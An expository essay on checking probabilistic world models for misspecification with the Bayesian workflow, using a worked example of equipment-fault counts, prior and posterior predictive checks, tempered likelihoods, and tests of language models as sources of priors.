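# Checking probabilistic world models for misspecification with the Bayesian workflow

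## What is a probabilistic world model, and when is it misspecified?

A probabilistic world model is a description of an environment, usually a computer program, that can simulate what happens there and assign a probability to each outcome. Epidemiologists use such programs to model outbreaks, particle physicists use them to model collisions, and engineers write them for the controllers of aircraft and self-driving cars. A world model can leave out most of the world, but it must cover the quantities people will ask about in enough detail to answer their questions.

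Any such model rests on assumptions, some of which will be false. Bayesian statisticians, who use probability to express uncertainty about unknown quantities as well as chance events, have developed many methods for finding out which assumptions are false and how much it matters. Many of these statisticians work with Stan, a programming language for statistical models. They call the repeated cycle of building, fitting, checking, comparing and revising models the Bayesian workflow.

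These methods are relevant to AI safety because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems should come with mathematical guarantees. In the simplest case, the guarantee is a proof that the system meets a safety specification, which is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. The proof uses a world model to describe the system's effects, so its conclusion is conditional on that model. If the model is wrong about what the specification limits, the real system can break the specification even though the proof is valid.

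### A year of faults

A hypothetical industrial site logs 730 equipment faults in 365 days, a mean of 2 a day. The usual first model for counts like these is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is θ (theta) faults a day, the probability of exactly k faults in a day is e^(−θ) θ^k / k!.

Nobody knows the rate exactly, so a Bayesian model also includes a distribution over its possible values. The two pieces multiply together into a generative model:

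p(y, θ) = p(θ) p(y | θ)

Here y stands for the data (the 365 counts), θ for whatever is unknown (here, the rate), and the vertical bar for "given". The factor p(θ) is the prior, the probability of each rate before anyone looks at the log. The factor p(y | θ) is the probability of the data at each rate. Statisticians call it the likelihood when y is the observed log. The model is generative because we can use it to simulate a log, by drawing a rate from the prior and then drawing 365 counts at that rate.

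Inference runs the other way, from the log to the rate. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the probability of each rate in the light of the data:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) p(y | θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". We multiply the prior probability of each rate by the probability of the observed log at that rate, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. *Posterior Predictive Sampling*, a chapter of the user guide for the Stan language, gives a small example of the same form with a gamma(1, 1) prior, which has a mean of 1 and favours low rates. With that prior and 730 faults in 365 days, the posterior for the rate centres on 2.00 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the prior has almost no influence on it.

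Most questions about a site concern future days rather than rates. Averaging the Poisson probabilities over the prior gives the prior predictive distribution, which is the forecast before any data. Averaging them over the posterior gives the posterior predictive distribution:

p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

where ỹ is a new observation. The average takes in two sorts of uncertainty: the rate is not exactly known, and even at a known rate the count varies by chance. For the fault log, the prior predictive probability of 10 or more faults in a day is 1 in 1,024. The posterior predictive probability is about 0.000048, or 1 in 21,000.

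*Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) points out that checking a model requires specifying more than inference does. Suppose an inspector tests 10 parts and finds 3 defective. She might have planned to test exactly 10 parts, or to continue until she found 3 defective ones. Both plans give the same posterior for the defect rate, because their likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. But a simulated repeat of the inspection always has 10 parts under the first plan and a varying number under the second. Comparing simulations with real data therefore requires a description of how the data were produced, which the likelihood alone does not determine. Many models also take inputs x that they do not model, written as p(y, θ | x). In a world model for an AI system, the system's own actions could be such inputs.

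### What Stan does with a model

A probabilistic programming language lets the user state a generative model and leaves the inference to general-purpose algorithms. In Stan the fault model looks like this:

```
data {
  int<lower=1> days;
  array[days] int<lower=0> faults;
}
parameters {
  real<lower=0> rate;
}
model {
  rate ~ gamma(1, 1);
  faults ~ poisson(rate);
}
generated quantities {
  int new_day = poisson_rng(rate);
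}
```

The line with `gamma` defines the prior, and the line with `poisson` defines the data model. The last block simulates one new day for each rate the algorithm returns.

For this model a formula gives the posterior exactly, but most models have no such formula. Stan's main method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that move step by step through the possible parameter values and, in the long run, visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They produce a list of parameter values, often a few thousand, called draws. The share of draws above 2.1 estimates the probability that the rate exceeds 2.1, and simulating a day from each draw gives a sample from the posterior predictive distribution. The estimates become more accurate with more draws, provided the algorithm has reached every region with substantial posterior probability. Among 4,000 simulated days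 we would expect only about 0.2 with 10 or more faults, which is too few to estimate the probability of such a day by counting. For rare events like this, it is better to compute the exact Poisson probability at each draw and average the results.

### A proof that succeeds about the wrong site

Suppose the site's safety specification requires the probability of 10 or more faults in a day to be below 1 in 10,000. Under a Poisson model with rate 2, a single sum proves that the specification holds, giving a probability of about 0.000046, less than half the limit. Including uncertainty about the rate raises the probability only to the 0.000048 above. The posterior puts more than 99 per cent of its weight on rates at which the specification holds.

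Suppose, though, that everything fails more often on some days, such as in hot weather or when a certain crew is on shift. If the daily rate follows a gamma distribution with mean 2 and variance 2, the daily counts follow a negative binomial distribution with mean 2 and variance 4. This is also the distribution of the number of tails before the second head when tossing a fair coin. A count of 10 or more means that the first 11 tosses contain at most one head, which has probability 12/2048, or about 0.0059.

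| | Poisson, rate 2 | Negative binomial, mean 2, variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean faults per day | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of a day with no faults | 0.135 | 0.250 |
| Probability of 5 or more | 0.053 | 0.109 |
| Probability of 10 or more | 0.000046 | 0.0059 |
| Average interval between such days | 59 years | 171 days |
| Specification | holds | fails |

The true probability is about 126 times the one in the proof and nearly 59 times the limit, even though no step of the proof is wrong. The log may also contain no day that is clearly inconsistent with the model, since about 12 per cent of year-long logs from the negative binomial site have no day with 10 or more faults.

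### Misspecification and its look-alikes

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generates the data. The Poisson model of this site is misspecified because a Poisson distribution's variance always equals its mean, but the site's counts have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so no rate matches both. The Stan user guide's chapter *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks* gives an example with a larger mismatch, in which simulated negative binomial counts have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5. A Poisson distribution with that mean has a standard deviation of only about 2.2.

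An analysis can also go wrong when the model on paper is good, for example through an error in the code. In Stan, the function `poisson` takes a rate and `poisson_log` takes the logarithm of a rate. A programmer who uses `poisson_log` where she meant `poisson` in the fault model will get an estimate near 0.69, the logarithm of 2. If she reads it as a rate, she will put the probability of 10 or more faults at about 4 in a billion. The computation would still run smoothly. Gelman and colleagues warn that a sampler's usual diagnostics do not protect against a program that correctly computes a different model from the one its author intended.

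Inference can also fail. Even when the program encodes the intended model, the algorithm may return draws that do not represent the posterior, for instance because a chain got stuck in a remote region of parameter values. Results computed from such draws do not follow from the model, so they should not be used to judge it.

Having too little data is a different problem, since the model and the computation may both be sound. Suppose the site really does follow a Poisson distribution, but the log covers only three days and 6 faults. The posterior for the rate is then wide, with a standard deviation of 0.66, and the posterior predictive probability of 10 or more faults in a day is about 0.00025. The specification fails only because the rate might still be high, and more days of logging would fix this. A longer log would not fix a Poisson model of the negative binomial site, because it would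 only narrow the posterior for the rate around 2 and leave the probability of 10 or more faults in a day at 0.000046.

Simulated data help to tell these cases apart. An analyst picks a rate, simulates a log from the model at that rate, and fits the model to it. If the fit misses the known rate badly, the cause must be the code, the algorithm, the amount of data or, occasionally, an unlucky simulation. It cannot be misspecification, because the model generated the log. Gelman and colleagues stress that success on simulated data does not guarantee sensible inferences from real data.

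### True models and adequate ones

Nearly every model of a real environment is misspecified under the strict definition. George Box wrote in *Science and Statistics* (1976) that all models are wrong, so scientists should watch for what is importantly wrong. Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath similarly argue in *Statistical Workflow* (2025) that analysts learn little from rejecting a model during model checking, because they already know that nearly all their models are wrong, and that it is more useful to explore where the model's problems lie.

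An analyst can hope for adequacy, meaning that the model is accurate enough for a stated purpose. The claim has to include the purpose, because a reader can't tell from "the model fits well" which uses it supports. The Poisson model is adequate for ordering the site's spare parts once a year. It predicts 730 faults a year, give or take 27, while the negative binomial predicts 730, give or take 38. But for the safety specification, the Poisson model is off by a factor of 126.

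Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue against claiming anything stronger than adequacy for a model in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They had in mind models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which governments were using to judge proposed waste sites such as the nuclear repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They argue that verifying a model means demonstrating its truth, which is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof, where the meaning of every symbol is fixed. Models of nature are open because their input parameters are incompletely known, they average over fine detail, and the measurements behind them rest on their own assumptions. A match between prediction and observation therefore doesn't prove that a model is true, because a false model can produce the same match.

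Two mistaken assumptions can cancel each other out, often without the modeller being able to tell. Different mechanisms can also produce identical data. In the fault log, for example, negative binomial counts could arise because the rate differs from day to day, or because one failure sets off others and faults come in clusters. With suitable parameters, the two mechanisms give exactly the same distribution of daily totals, so no number of daily totals could distinguish them. This is a serious problem for a model that has to predict the effects of actions, because isolating the machines from one another would help if failures trigger one another but do nothing if only the day-to-day rate varies.

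Oreskes and colleagues also separate checking the code from checking the model. When a numerical program reproduces a known exact solution, that is good evidence that the program works, but no evidence that the model correctly describes the ground under Nevada. They also criticize hydrologists' practice of tuning a model to half of the data and "verifying" it on the other half. The model typically fits the second half poorly, so the modellers adjust it again, and the supposed test becomes more tuning. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy".

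Their logical argument applies to every empirical claim, so it cannot by itself show that one model deserves less trust than another. They do allow for differences of degree, since confirming observations make a model more probable, especially when the observations are numerous and varied. They recommend that scientists describe a model's performance as good, fair or poor instead of calling the model valid. Adequacy can therefore still be a goal, though a claim that a model will be adequate on future days goes beyond the data that support it.

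### The loop

If every model is wrong somewhere, fitting one model once is a poor way to find out where. Box (1976) described science as an iteration between theory and practice. Box (1980), in *Sampling inference, Bayes' inference, and robustness in the advancement of learning*, divided the work into estimation, in which the analyst assumes a model and infers its parameters, and criticism, in which the analyst compares the model's predictive distribution with the data. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, complained that statistical theory had made investigation look static, with one model, one dataset and one analysis. He imagined ten competent teams working on the same problem. They would start from different places and choose different variables, but could still reach similar conclusions because each would keep correcting itself against the facts.

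Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, objected to a common picture of Bayesian work in which the statistician writes down a single model and everything else follows automatically from Bayes' theorem. Rubin wanted additional tools, including posterior predictive distributions to monitor whether a model is adequate for the data.

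Faster computers and languages like Stan made it practical to fit many models to one problem, and in 2020 Gelman and colleagues described the full cycle of building, checking and revising them. An analyst starts from a model that worked on a similar problem. Before fitting it, she simulates data from it to see whether its assumptions imply anything absurd. She then fits the model and checks that the computation can be trusted. Next she compares the fitted model with the data, asks how much the conclusions depend on particular assumptions or observations, changes whatever looks wrong, and repeats the process. She keeps earlier models for comparison, because the difference between two fits often shows the effect of an added assumption. Gelman and colleagues regard the hopelessly wrong models as unavoidable steps towards useful ones.

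The steps have no strict order, and few analyses include all of them. *Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2026), a book that expands the approach with sixteen case studies, presents it as a flexible framework and expressly not as a checklist. The workflow has no fixed rule for when to stop. The 2020 paper accepts that analysts will take shortcuts, depending on how much time and computing power they have and how severe the penalty is for being wrong.

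## Can Bayesian updating discover by itself that the model is wrong?

Bayes' theorem distributes probability only among the parameter values that a model allows. It rescales the posterior to add up to 1, however badly all of those values fit the data. Updating on more data therefore makes an analyst surer about which value is best without showing whether any of them fits well.

The fault log is an extreme case. In the product of the 365 Poisson probabilities, the factor containing the rate depends only on the number of days and the total number of faults. A log with exactly 2 faults every day therefore gives the same posterior as a log with 730 faults on one day and none on the rest. For this total, the posterior standard deviation is √731/366, or about 0.074, whether the true variance of the site's daily counts is 2 or 4.

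The posterior is also overconfident about the safety specification. Its central 95 per cent covers rates from about 1.86 to 2.14, for which the Poisson probability of 10 or more faults in a day is between about 0.000025 and 0.000082. That whole range is below the limit of 0.0001, but the true probability at the negative binomial site is 0.0059, about 70 times the top of the range.

### Where the posterior settles

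With enough data, the posterior usually gathers around the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the true one. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If q(k) is the true probability of k faults and p(k | θ) is the model's, the divergence is

D(θ) = Σ q(k) log [q(k) / p(k | θ)]

with the sum running over all possible counts. It is the average amount by which the log probability of an observation under the true distribution exceeds its log probability under the model. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and infinite if the model rules out something that can happen.

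For a Poisson model of counts with a true mean of 2, the part of D(θ) that depends on the rate is θ − 2 log θ, which is smallest at θ = 2. Against the negative binomial site the divergence there is 0.135. At a rate of 2.2 it is larger by 0.0094. After n days the posterior is roughly

p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) exp(−n [D(θ) − D*])

where D* is the smallest divergence any rate achieves. After a year, a rate of 2.2 has about 3 per cent of the posterior density of a rate of 2, prior aside. After ten years the ratio is about 10⁻¹⁵. The number that measures how wrong the best Poisson model is, D* = 0.135, has no effect on any of this. It lowers the likelihood of every rate by the same factor, and the rescaling cancels it. If the site really did follow a Poisson distribution with rate 2, D* would be zero and the posterior would look the same.

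Berk proved in 1966 that the posterior converges to the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the true one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, described the posterior's shape as it converges. For independent observations, their main conditions are that there is a single closest parameter value, that its divergence from the true distribution is finite, that the prior gives some probability to its neighbourhood, that the model varies smoothly there, and that distant parameter values can be distinguished from it using the data. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the parameter value that makes the data most probable.

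The width of that normal distribution can be wrong because it depends on the noise the model assumes. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the model assumes a variance of 1, and a 95 per cent interval can contain the closest value almost never or almost always, depending on the real variance. In the fault log, the average count would vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.105 instead of the 0.074 the model implies, so the nominal 95 per cent intervals would contain the closest rate about 83 per cent of the time.

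The conditions matter more in large models. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) assumes a limit on the model's complexity as well as enough prior probability near the closest point. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the second condition alone is not enough. The result is robust for simple models. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) drops the technical smoothness assumptions when the log-likelihood and the log of the prior are both concave, as they are in the fault model.

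### Probabilities over several wrong models

An analyst who doubts the Poisson model can add rival models and compute a posterior probability for each. She multiplies a model's prior probability by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over that model's prior. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor.

Suppose the only alternative to the Poisson she considers is the geometric distribution, the number of tails before the first head with a biased coin. With a mean of 2 it has a variance of 6, so it is wrong too, but its divergence from the true distribution is only 0.030. The log odds in its favour grow by 0.105 a day on average, reaching about 38 after a year, or odds of more than 10¹⁶ to 1. She would be almost certain of a model that puts the probability of 10 or more faults at 0.017, three times the true value. The posterior probability shows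 only that the geometric model is closer to the true distribution than the Poisson is.

In that comparison the better model almost always wins. But when two wrong models are about equally far from the truth, the log odds drift like a random walk, and with enough data they usually favour one model heavily for no good reason. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found signs of overconfidence in published work. In a well-known comparison of nine versions of a macroeconomic model, one version had a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison. In 35 per cent of the resamples one version's probability exceeded 0.99, but that version varied among five of the nine. They also reanalysed a brain-imaging comparison that had put a probability of 1.00 on sound entering a network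 through one region. Some resamples of its 25 subjects conclusively supported another region.

Oelrich and colleagues traced the problem to the Bayes factor's variability from sample to sample, which they derived for linear regression. This variability is large when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, or when each has flexibility that the other lacks. It increases further when the models understate the noise in the data. It is therefore risky to represent uncertainty about the environment by specifying a few distinct world models and using the data to choose among them.

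### Gelman and Shalizi's case for checking from outside

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2011) concludes that model checking has to happen outside Bayesian updating. It compares the situation to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one person acts for another who cannot fully supervise the work. The agent is the ideal Bayesian reasoner, which software now approximates. It has a prior and a likelihood, learns only by conditioning on data, and assumes that some parameter value is exactly true. The principal is the scientist, who knows that this assumption is wrong.

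Classical theorems guarantee that the agent will converge on the truth with probability 1, but that probability comes from the agent's own prior. If the prior leaves out the truth, it also gives probability zero to the datasets on which convergence fails. The scientist also cannot solve the problem by adding "none of the above" to the list of hypotheses. She would need a probability for the data under that hypothesis, and Gelman and Shalizi point out that even if she could calculate one, including it could substantially change the rest of the posterior.

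They propose trying to falsify the model instead, by looking for ways in which the real data differ from what the fitted model implies. This doesn't require a rival model. Physicists around 1900 could tell that Newtonian physics had problems before they had relativity. A passed test supports the model only if the test would probably have failed had the model been wrong in the relevant way. On the fault log, comparing the total number of faults with the model's prediction is a useless test, because the fit guarantees a match. Checking the variance of the counts is a good test. In a year of Poisson counts at rate 2, the variance would seldom fall outside 1.7 to 2.3, so a value near 4 would show that the model is wrong.

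Their main example comes from Gelman's research on income and voting in the United States. The first model let states differ in how Republican they were overall, but assumed that income had the same effect on voting everywhere. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. A model with a separate income effect for each state fitted better and showed a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the researchers tried to estimate votes by ethnic group, found that this model failed too, and expanded it again. They never computed the probability that any of these models was true. Bayesian inference was still essential because it let them fit models detailed enough to describe small states with few survey respondents.

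### Would a richer set of models be enough?

A committed Bayesian can reply that the scientist left out models she was willing to consider, and that she should add them and compute the posterior over the enlarged set. Gelman and Shalizi quote this argument from a 1995 textbook by Mark Schervish.

Expanding the model works very well on the fault log. A negative binomial model with an adjustable variance includes both the true distribution and, as a limiting case, the Poisson. After a year, the data would favour it over the plain Poisson by odds of roughly 10²¹ to 1. Gelman and Shalizi themselves prefer this kind of expansion to choosing between separate models.

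They object that nobody can list every distribution that might be correct. The wider fault model, for example, still treats the days as independent. If hot spells raise the fault rate for a week at a time, its posterior will narrow as usual without revealing the problem. Even "nonparametric" models, which can fit almost any distribution, rest on assumptions of this sort. So updating can only find errors that the analyst has already allowed for, whereas a graph can sometimes reveal one she missed.

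Other critics accept the checking but question its philosophical basis. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have found flaws if there were any. In Gelman, Haig and colleagues (2019), *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*, the psychologist Brian Haig writes that she is willing to separate Bayesian methods from their traditional philosophy. She thinks they need new foundations in error statistics, which judges a method by how often it would lead to mistakes. Haig describes his own 2013 commentary with Denny Borsboom as sympathetic but critical, and notes that Gelman considers his own philosophy underdeveloped. Mayo's requirement matters in practice because passing a check supports a safety claim only if we know how often a dangerously wrong model would pass it.

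### Tempering the likelihood

Some statisticians have tried to make updating itself more cautious. They raise the likelihood to a power η (eta), usually between 0 and 1:

p_η(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) p(y | θ)^η

With η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. Values in between give a tempered posterior, in which each observation has less weight. Grünwald and van Ommen call η the learning rate.

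Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed that Bayesian updating can favour the wrong curve when the models misdescribe the noise, even if the right curve is among them. They simulated data in which the right curve was a flat line at zero. About half the points were scattered randomly around the line, and the rest sat exactly on it at a single spot. Their models were polynomials of degree up to 50, all of which assumed the same noise everywhere. The flat line was one of them and had substantial prior probability. After 100 points, the ordinary posterior still favoured complicated curves that predicted badly. When they removed the noiseless points, the ordinary posterior did very well.

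This happens because a blend of models can be closer to the truth than any single model in the set. Here, averaging the complicated curves gave a forecast with little noise at the special spot and more elsewhere. That forecast resembled the real data better than any constant-noise model could, even though the individual curves were poor. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian methods doesn't help, because they score the blended forecast and so lead to η near 1. The SafeBayes algorithm instead draws single parameter values from the posterior and scores how well each predicts the next observation. It chose η of about 0.4 and predicted well.

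Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, attributes a related failure in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments partly to the priors and partly to the large number of coefficients relative to the data. Her point about the priors is weaker than it seems, because her calculation uses 40 for a setting that their supplement gives as 1/40. But sample size clearly matters. In experiments with a single large model, Grünwald and van Ommen found that the ordinary posterior eventually recovered, after far more data than a correct model would need.

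Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive a tempered likelihood differently. They condition on the model producing data close to the observed data, rather than exactly the observed data. In one example, the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, but slight corruption of the records makes heads appear 51 per cent of the time. With enough tosses, the ordinary posterior rejects fairness. Their posterior, with a tolerance of 2 percentage points, still favours fairness, but rejects it when heads appear 56 per cent of the time. It never narrows to a point, however much data arrives. The analyst has to choose the tolerance, which means judging in advance how wrong the model is.

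Tempering barely improves predictions for the fault log. Bochkina reviews a way of choosing η that matches the posterior's width to the real variability of the estimate, and for this site it gives η = 1/2. The standard deviation of the rate rises from 0.074 to 0.104, which is about right. But the predicted probability of 10 or more faults rises only from 0.000048 to 0.000049, because the posterior still centres on a Poisson distribution with rate 2. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) shows more generally that, under its conditions, a tempered posterior concentrates around the same closest parameter value as the ordinary one.

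Grünwald and van Ommen write that after lowering η, "we cannot hope that our model of reality has improved". The method finds the best member of the set for tasks on which closeness in divergence guarantees good performance, such as predicting averages with a linear model. For other tasks, such as estimating the chance of a rare bad day, the closest member may be useless. They suggest treating a chosen η well below 1 as a warning that the model needs revision. On the fault log, though, the analyst gets η = 1/2 by comparing the real variance of the counts with the Poisson variance, and that comparison already shows that the model is wrong.

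## What can be checked before any data arrive?

A generative model can simulate data before it is fitted, so an analyst can find some of its faults before any real data arrive. In a prior predictive check, she draws parameters from the prior, simulates a dataset from them, and computes a few quantities that an expert understands, such as the total for the year or the worst day. She repeats this perhaps a thousand times and compares the results with what the expert considers possible. If too many fall outside that range, she revises the prior or the rest of the model and simulates again. Schad, Betancourt and Vasishth (2019), in *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science*, trace the idea to I. J. Good's "device of imaginary results" of 1950 and advise choosing thresholds for extreme values before running the simulations.

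The check is useful because experts seldom have opinions about parameters. Suppose the analyst models the logarithm of the daily fault rate with a normal(0, 10) prior, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The 97.5 per cent point of this prior is e^19.6, or more than 300 million faults a day, even though the prior looks like a modest way to express ignorance. About a quarter of the simulated sites average over 1,000 faults a day, and slightly more than a quarter average less than one a year. With a normal(0, 1) prior, the central 95 per cent runs from one fault a week to 7 a day, a range that a site manager could recognise.

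With 730 faults in the log, the two priors lead to almost the same posterior, so the absurd one does little harm to the estimate of the rate. The choice of prior matters when data are scarce, and it affects Bayes factors however much data there is. Switching from normal(0, 1) to normal(0, 10) divides the marginal likelihood of the Poisson model by about 8, because the wider prior spreads its probability over rates that are inconsistent with the log.

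### Priors that are absurd only in combination

Suppose the model now includes 20 inputs, such as temperature and machine age, all scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each has a coefficient with a normal(0, 1) prior, which looks reasonable for a single input because a coefficient of 1 multiplies the rate by 2.7 when the input is one standard deviation above average. With all 20 inputs, the log rate is a sum of 21 uncertain terms, and its variance on a typical day is about 21. This raises the 97.5 per cent point of the rate from 7 faults a day to about 8,000. Reducing the prior standard deviation of each coefficient to 0.22 lowers it to 16.

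Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, argue for this reason that analysts should judge priors jointly, through the data they imply. Their example concerns fine particles in the air, known as PM2.5, which 2,980 ground monitors measure directly and satellites estimate everywhere. The model predicts the log of the ground measurement from the log of the satellite estimate, with an intercept and slope that vary by region:

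log PM2.5 = β₀ + β₀ⱼ + (β₁ + β₁ⱼ) log(satellite) + noise

Here j is the region, and τ₀ and τ₁ are the standard deviations of the regional shifts β₀ⱼ and β₁ⱼ. Gabry and colleagues first tried priors that might be called vague in a textbook: normal with variance 100 for β₀ and β₁, and inverse-gamma(1, 100) for τ₀² and τ₁². These priors produced physically impossible simulated data. For example, a slope of 10 is one standard deviation from the prior mean. With that slope and a zero intercept, a satellite estimate of 20 micrograms per cubic metre leads to a prediction of 20^10 micrograms, or about ten tonnes of dust per cubic metre, which is denser than steel.

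Since the satellite estimates are roughly right, Gabry and colleagues then centred the prior for the intercept on 0 and the prior for the slope on 1, each with standard deviation 1, and gave τ₀ and τ₁ half-normal priors with scale 1. The simulations became far more plausible, though some still exceeded 22,000 micrograms. They want a prior that can generate any plausible dataset, including extreme ones, but no completely implausible ones. Their second attempt is still loose by that standard, as they more or less admit, but it removes the most absurd simulations, and the data can constrain the model further.

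Schad and colleagues found the same problem in research on reading. Their data came from an experiment in which 37 people read Chinese sentences piece by piece, and the model described the log of the reading time for one word in milliseconds. Some earlier studies had used a normal(0, 10) prior for the average. One standard deviation above that prior's mean corresponds to 22 seconds for a word, and two correspond to 135 hours. The simulated differences between two types of sentence often exceeded 2 seconds, although the expected effect was small. Schad and colleagues changed the prior on the average to normal(6, 0.6), centred on 403 milliseconds, and reduced the standard deviation of the prior on the effect from 1 to 0.05. Most simulated differences then fell below 200 milliseconds.

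### Finding a wrong likelihood

The same simulations can expose errors in parts of the model other than the prior. Among fault logs simulated from the Poisson model that average about 2 faults a day, fewer than 2 per cent contain a day with 10 or more faults. At the negative binomial site, about 88 per cent of years contain such a day. A manager who remembers a day like that in most years could reject the Poisson model before anyone opens the log, but she will approve it if she remembers only annual totals.

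Errors can also enter after the fit, when the analyst computes the quantity of interest. Sennhenn-Reulen (2025), in *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)*, discusses the growth of an "average tree" across forest stands. If the log of growth varies from stand to stand with variance σ², setting the stand effect to zero gives the growth in a typical stand, but the average over stands is larger by a factor of e^(σ²/2). The proposed check simulates data from the prior, fits the model to each simulated dataset, and tests the derived quantity against predictions for an explicitly defined population.

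Such a mistake could reverse the conclusion about the fault site. Suppose the log of the daily rate follows a normal distribution, the rate has mean 2 and variance 2, and the analyst's model matches this exactly. The rate on a typical day is 1.63, and the probability of 10 or more faults at that rate is about 0.0000085, well below the limit of 1 in 10,000. Averaged over all days, the probability is about 0.007, which is above the limit. An analyst who uses only the typical day's rate will therefore certify an unsafe site, even though the model is correct.

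### Comparing the prior with the data

Once the data arrive, the prior predictive distribution can also serve as a formal test. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, write it as

p = Pr[ p(y) ≤ p(y_obs) ]

where y is a dataset simulated from the prior predictive distribution and y_obs is the real one. A small value means that the model would rarely produce data as improbable as those observed. Because this overall check doesn't show what is wrong, they recommend separate checks on particular features of the data.

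It also tests the prior and the likelihood together, so a bad prior can cast suspicion on an excellent model, as Bayarri and Berger (2000) point out. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, therefore separate them. They use a minimal sufficient statistic T, the smallest summary of the data that determines the likelihood up to a constant factor. For the Poisson model, T is the total number of faults. The prior predictive distribution then splits in two:

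p(y) = p(y | T) p(T)

The first factor doesn't depend on the prior, so it can test the likelihood alone. Under any Poisson model, 730 faults would fall at random over the 365 days, whatever the prior on the rate, so a variance near 4 in the daily counts is evidence against all such models. We can test the prior with the second factor by checking whether the observed T is surprising. Evans and Moshonov call a surprising T a prior-data conflict. They advise checking the likelihood first, because testing the prior is of little use if the likelihood is wrong.

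In one example, a beta(5, 20) prior puts most of its weight on success rates below one half. The p-value was 0.000117 when 9 out of 10 trials succeeded and 0.74 when 1 out of 10 did. For the fault log with its gamma(1, 1) prior, the p-value is the prior predictive probability of a total of 730 or more, which is 0.14, so there is no conflict between the prior and the data. But the result would be the same at the Poisson site and the negative binomial site, because the test uses only the total.

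Vague priors weaken the test. For n normal observations with variance 1 and a normal prior with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the p-value is

p = 2[1 − Φ(|x̄ − μ₀| / √(σ₀² + 1/n))]

where x̄ is the observed average and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As σ₀ grows, p approaches 1 for any data. If we apply the formula to the log of the fault rate, with the normal(0, 10) prior, the real log gives 0.94, and a busier site would need more than 300 million faults a day to fall below 0.05. A prior this vague is almost impossible to contradict. "Noninformative" priors that don't integrate to 1 are worse still, since they have no prior predictive distribution to test against. Bailey and Box note that checks on residuals, the deviations of individual observations from the fit, remain available even then.

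The p-value can also depend on how the data were collected. With a uniform prior on the defect rate, the inspector who found 3 defective parts among 10 gets a p-value of 1 if she planned to test 10 parts, but 0.3 if she planned to stop at the third defect. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) describes a related problem, that different minimal sufficient statistics can give different p-values, and proposes a check that avoids it.

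More data will eventually overwhelm a conflicting prior, but not a wrong likelihood. Statisticians disagree about what to do with the prior until then. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) suggests using progressively weaker priors until the conflict disappears. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns that simply making the prior diffuse biases the analysis. The eightfold change in the Poisson model's marginal likelihood illustrates this danger.

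### Priors from experts and language models

Statisticians have long used structured interviews to turn expert knowledge into priors. This process, called elicitation, is slow, and experts are often overconfident. Language models are a cheap alternative, and researchers have now tested them fairly thoroughly.

Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for priors on the causes of heart disease and the strength of concrete. All three got the directions of the effects right, but their priors were often too narrow or too wide. For heart disease, each model proposed a narrower and a wider set of priors and gave the narrower one 60 to 65 per cent confidence. The wider set was much closer to the estimates from the data for Claude and Gemini, but ChatGPT's was so wide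 that it did worse than its narrower one.

Language models are overconfident about population statistics as well as regression coefficients. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for population statistics with 95 per cent intervals. The intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help. Hobor and colleagues brought coverage close to 95 per cent by widening the intervals according to the errors on a sample of questions with known answers. That correction relies on new questions resembling those in the sample, which is hard to establish for a parameter nobody has measured.

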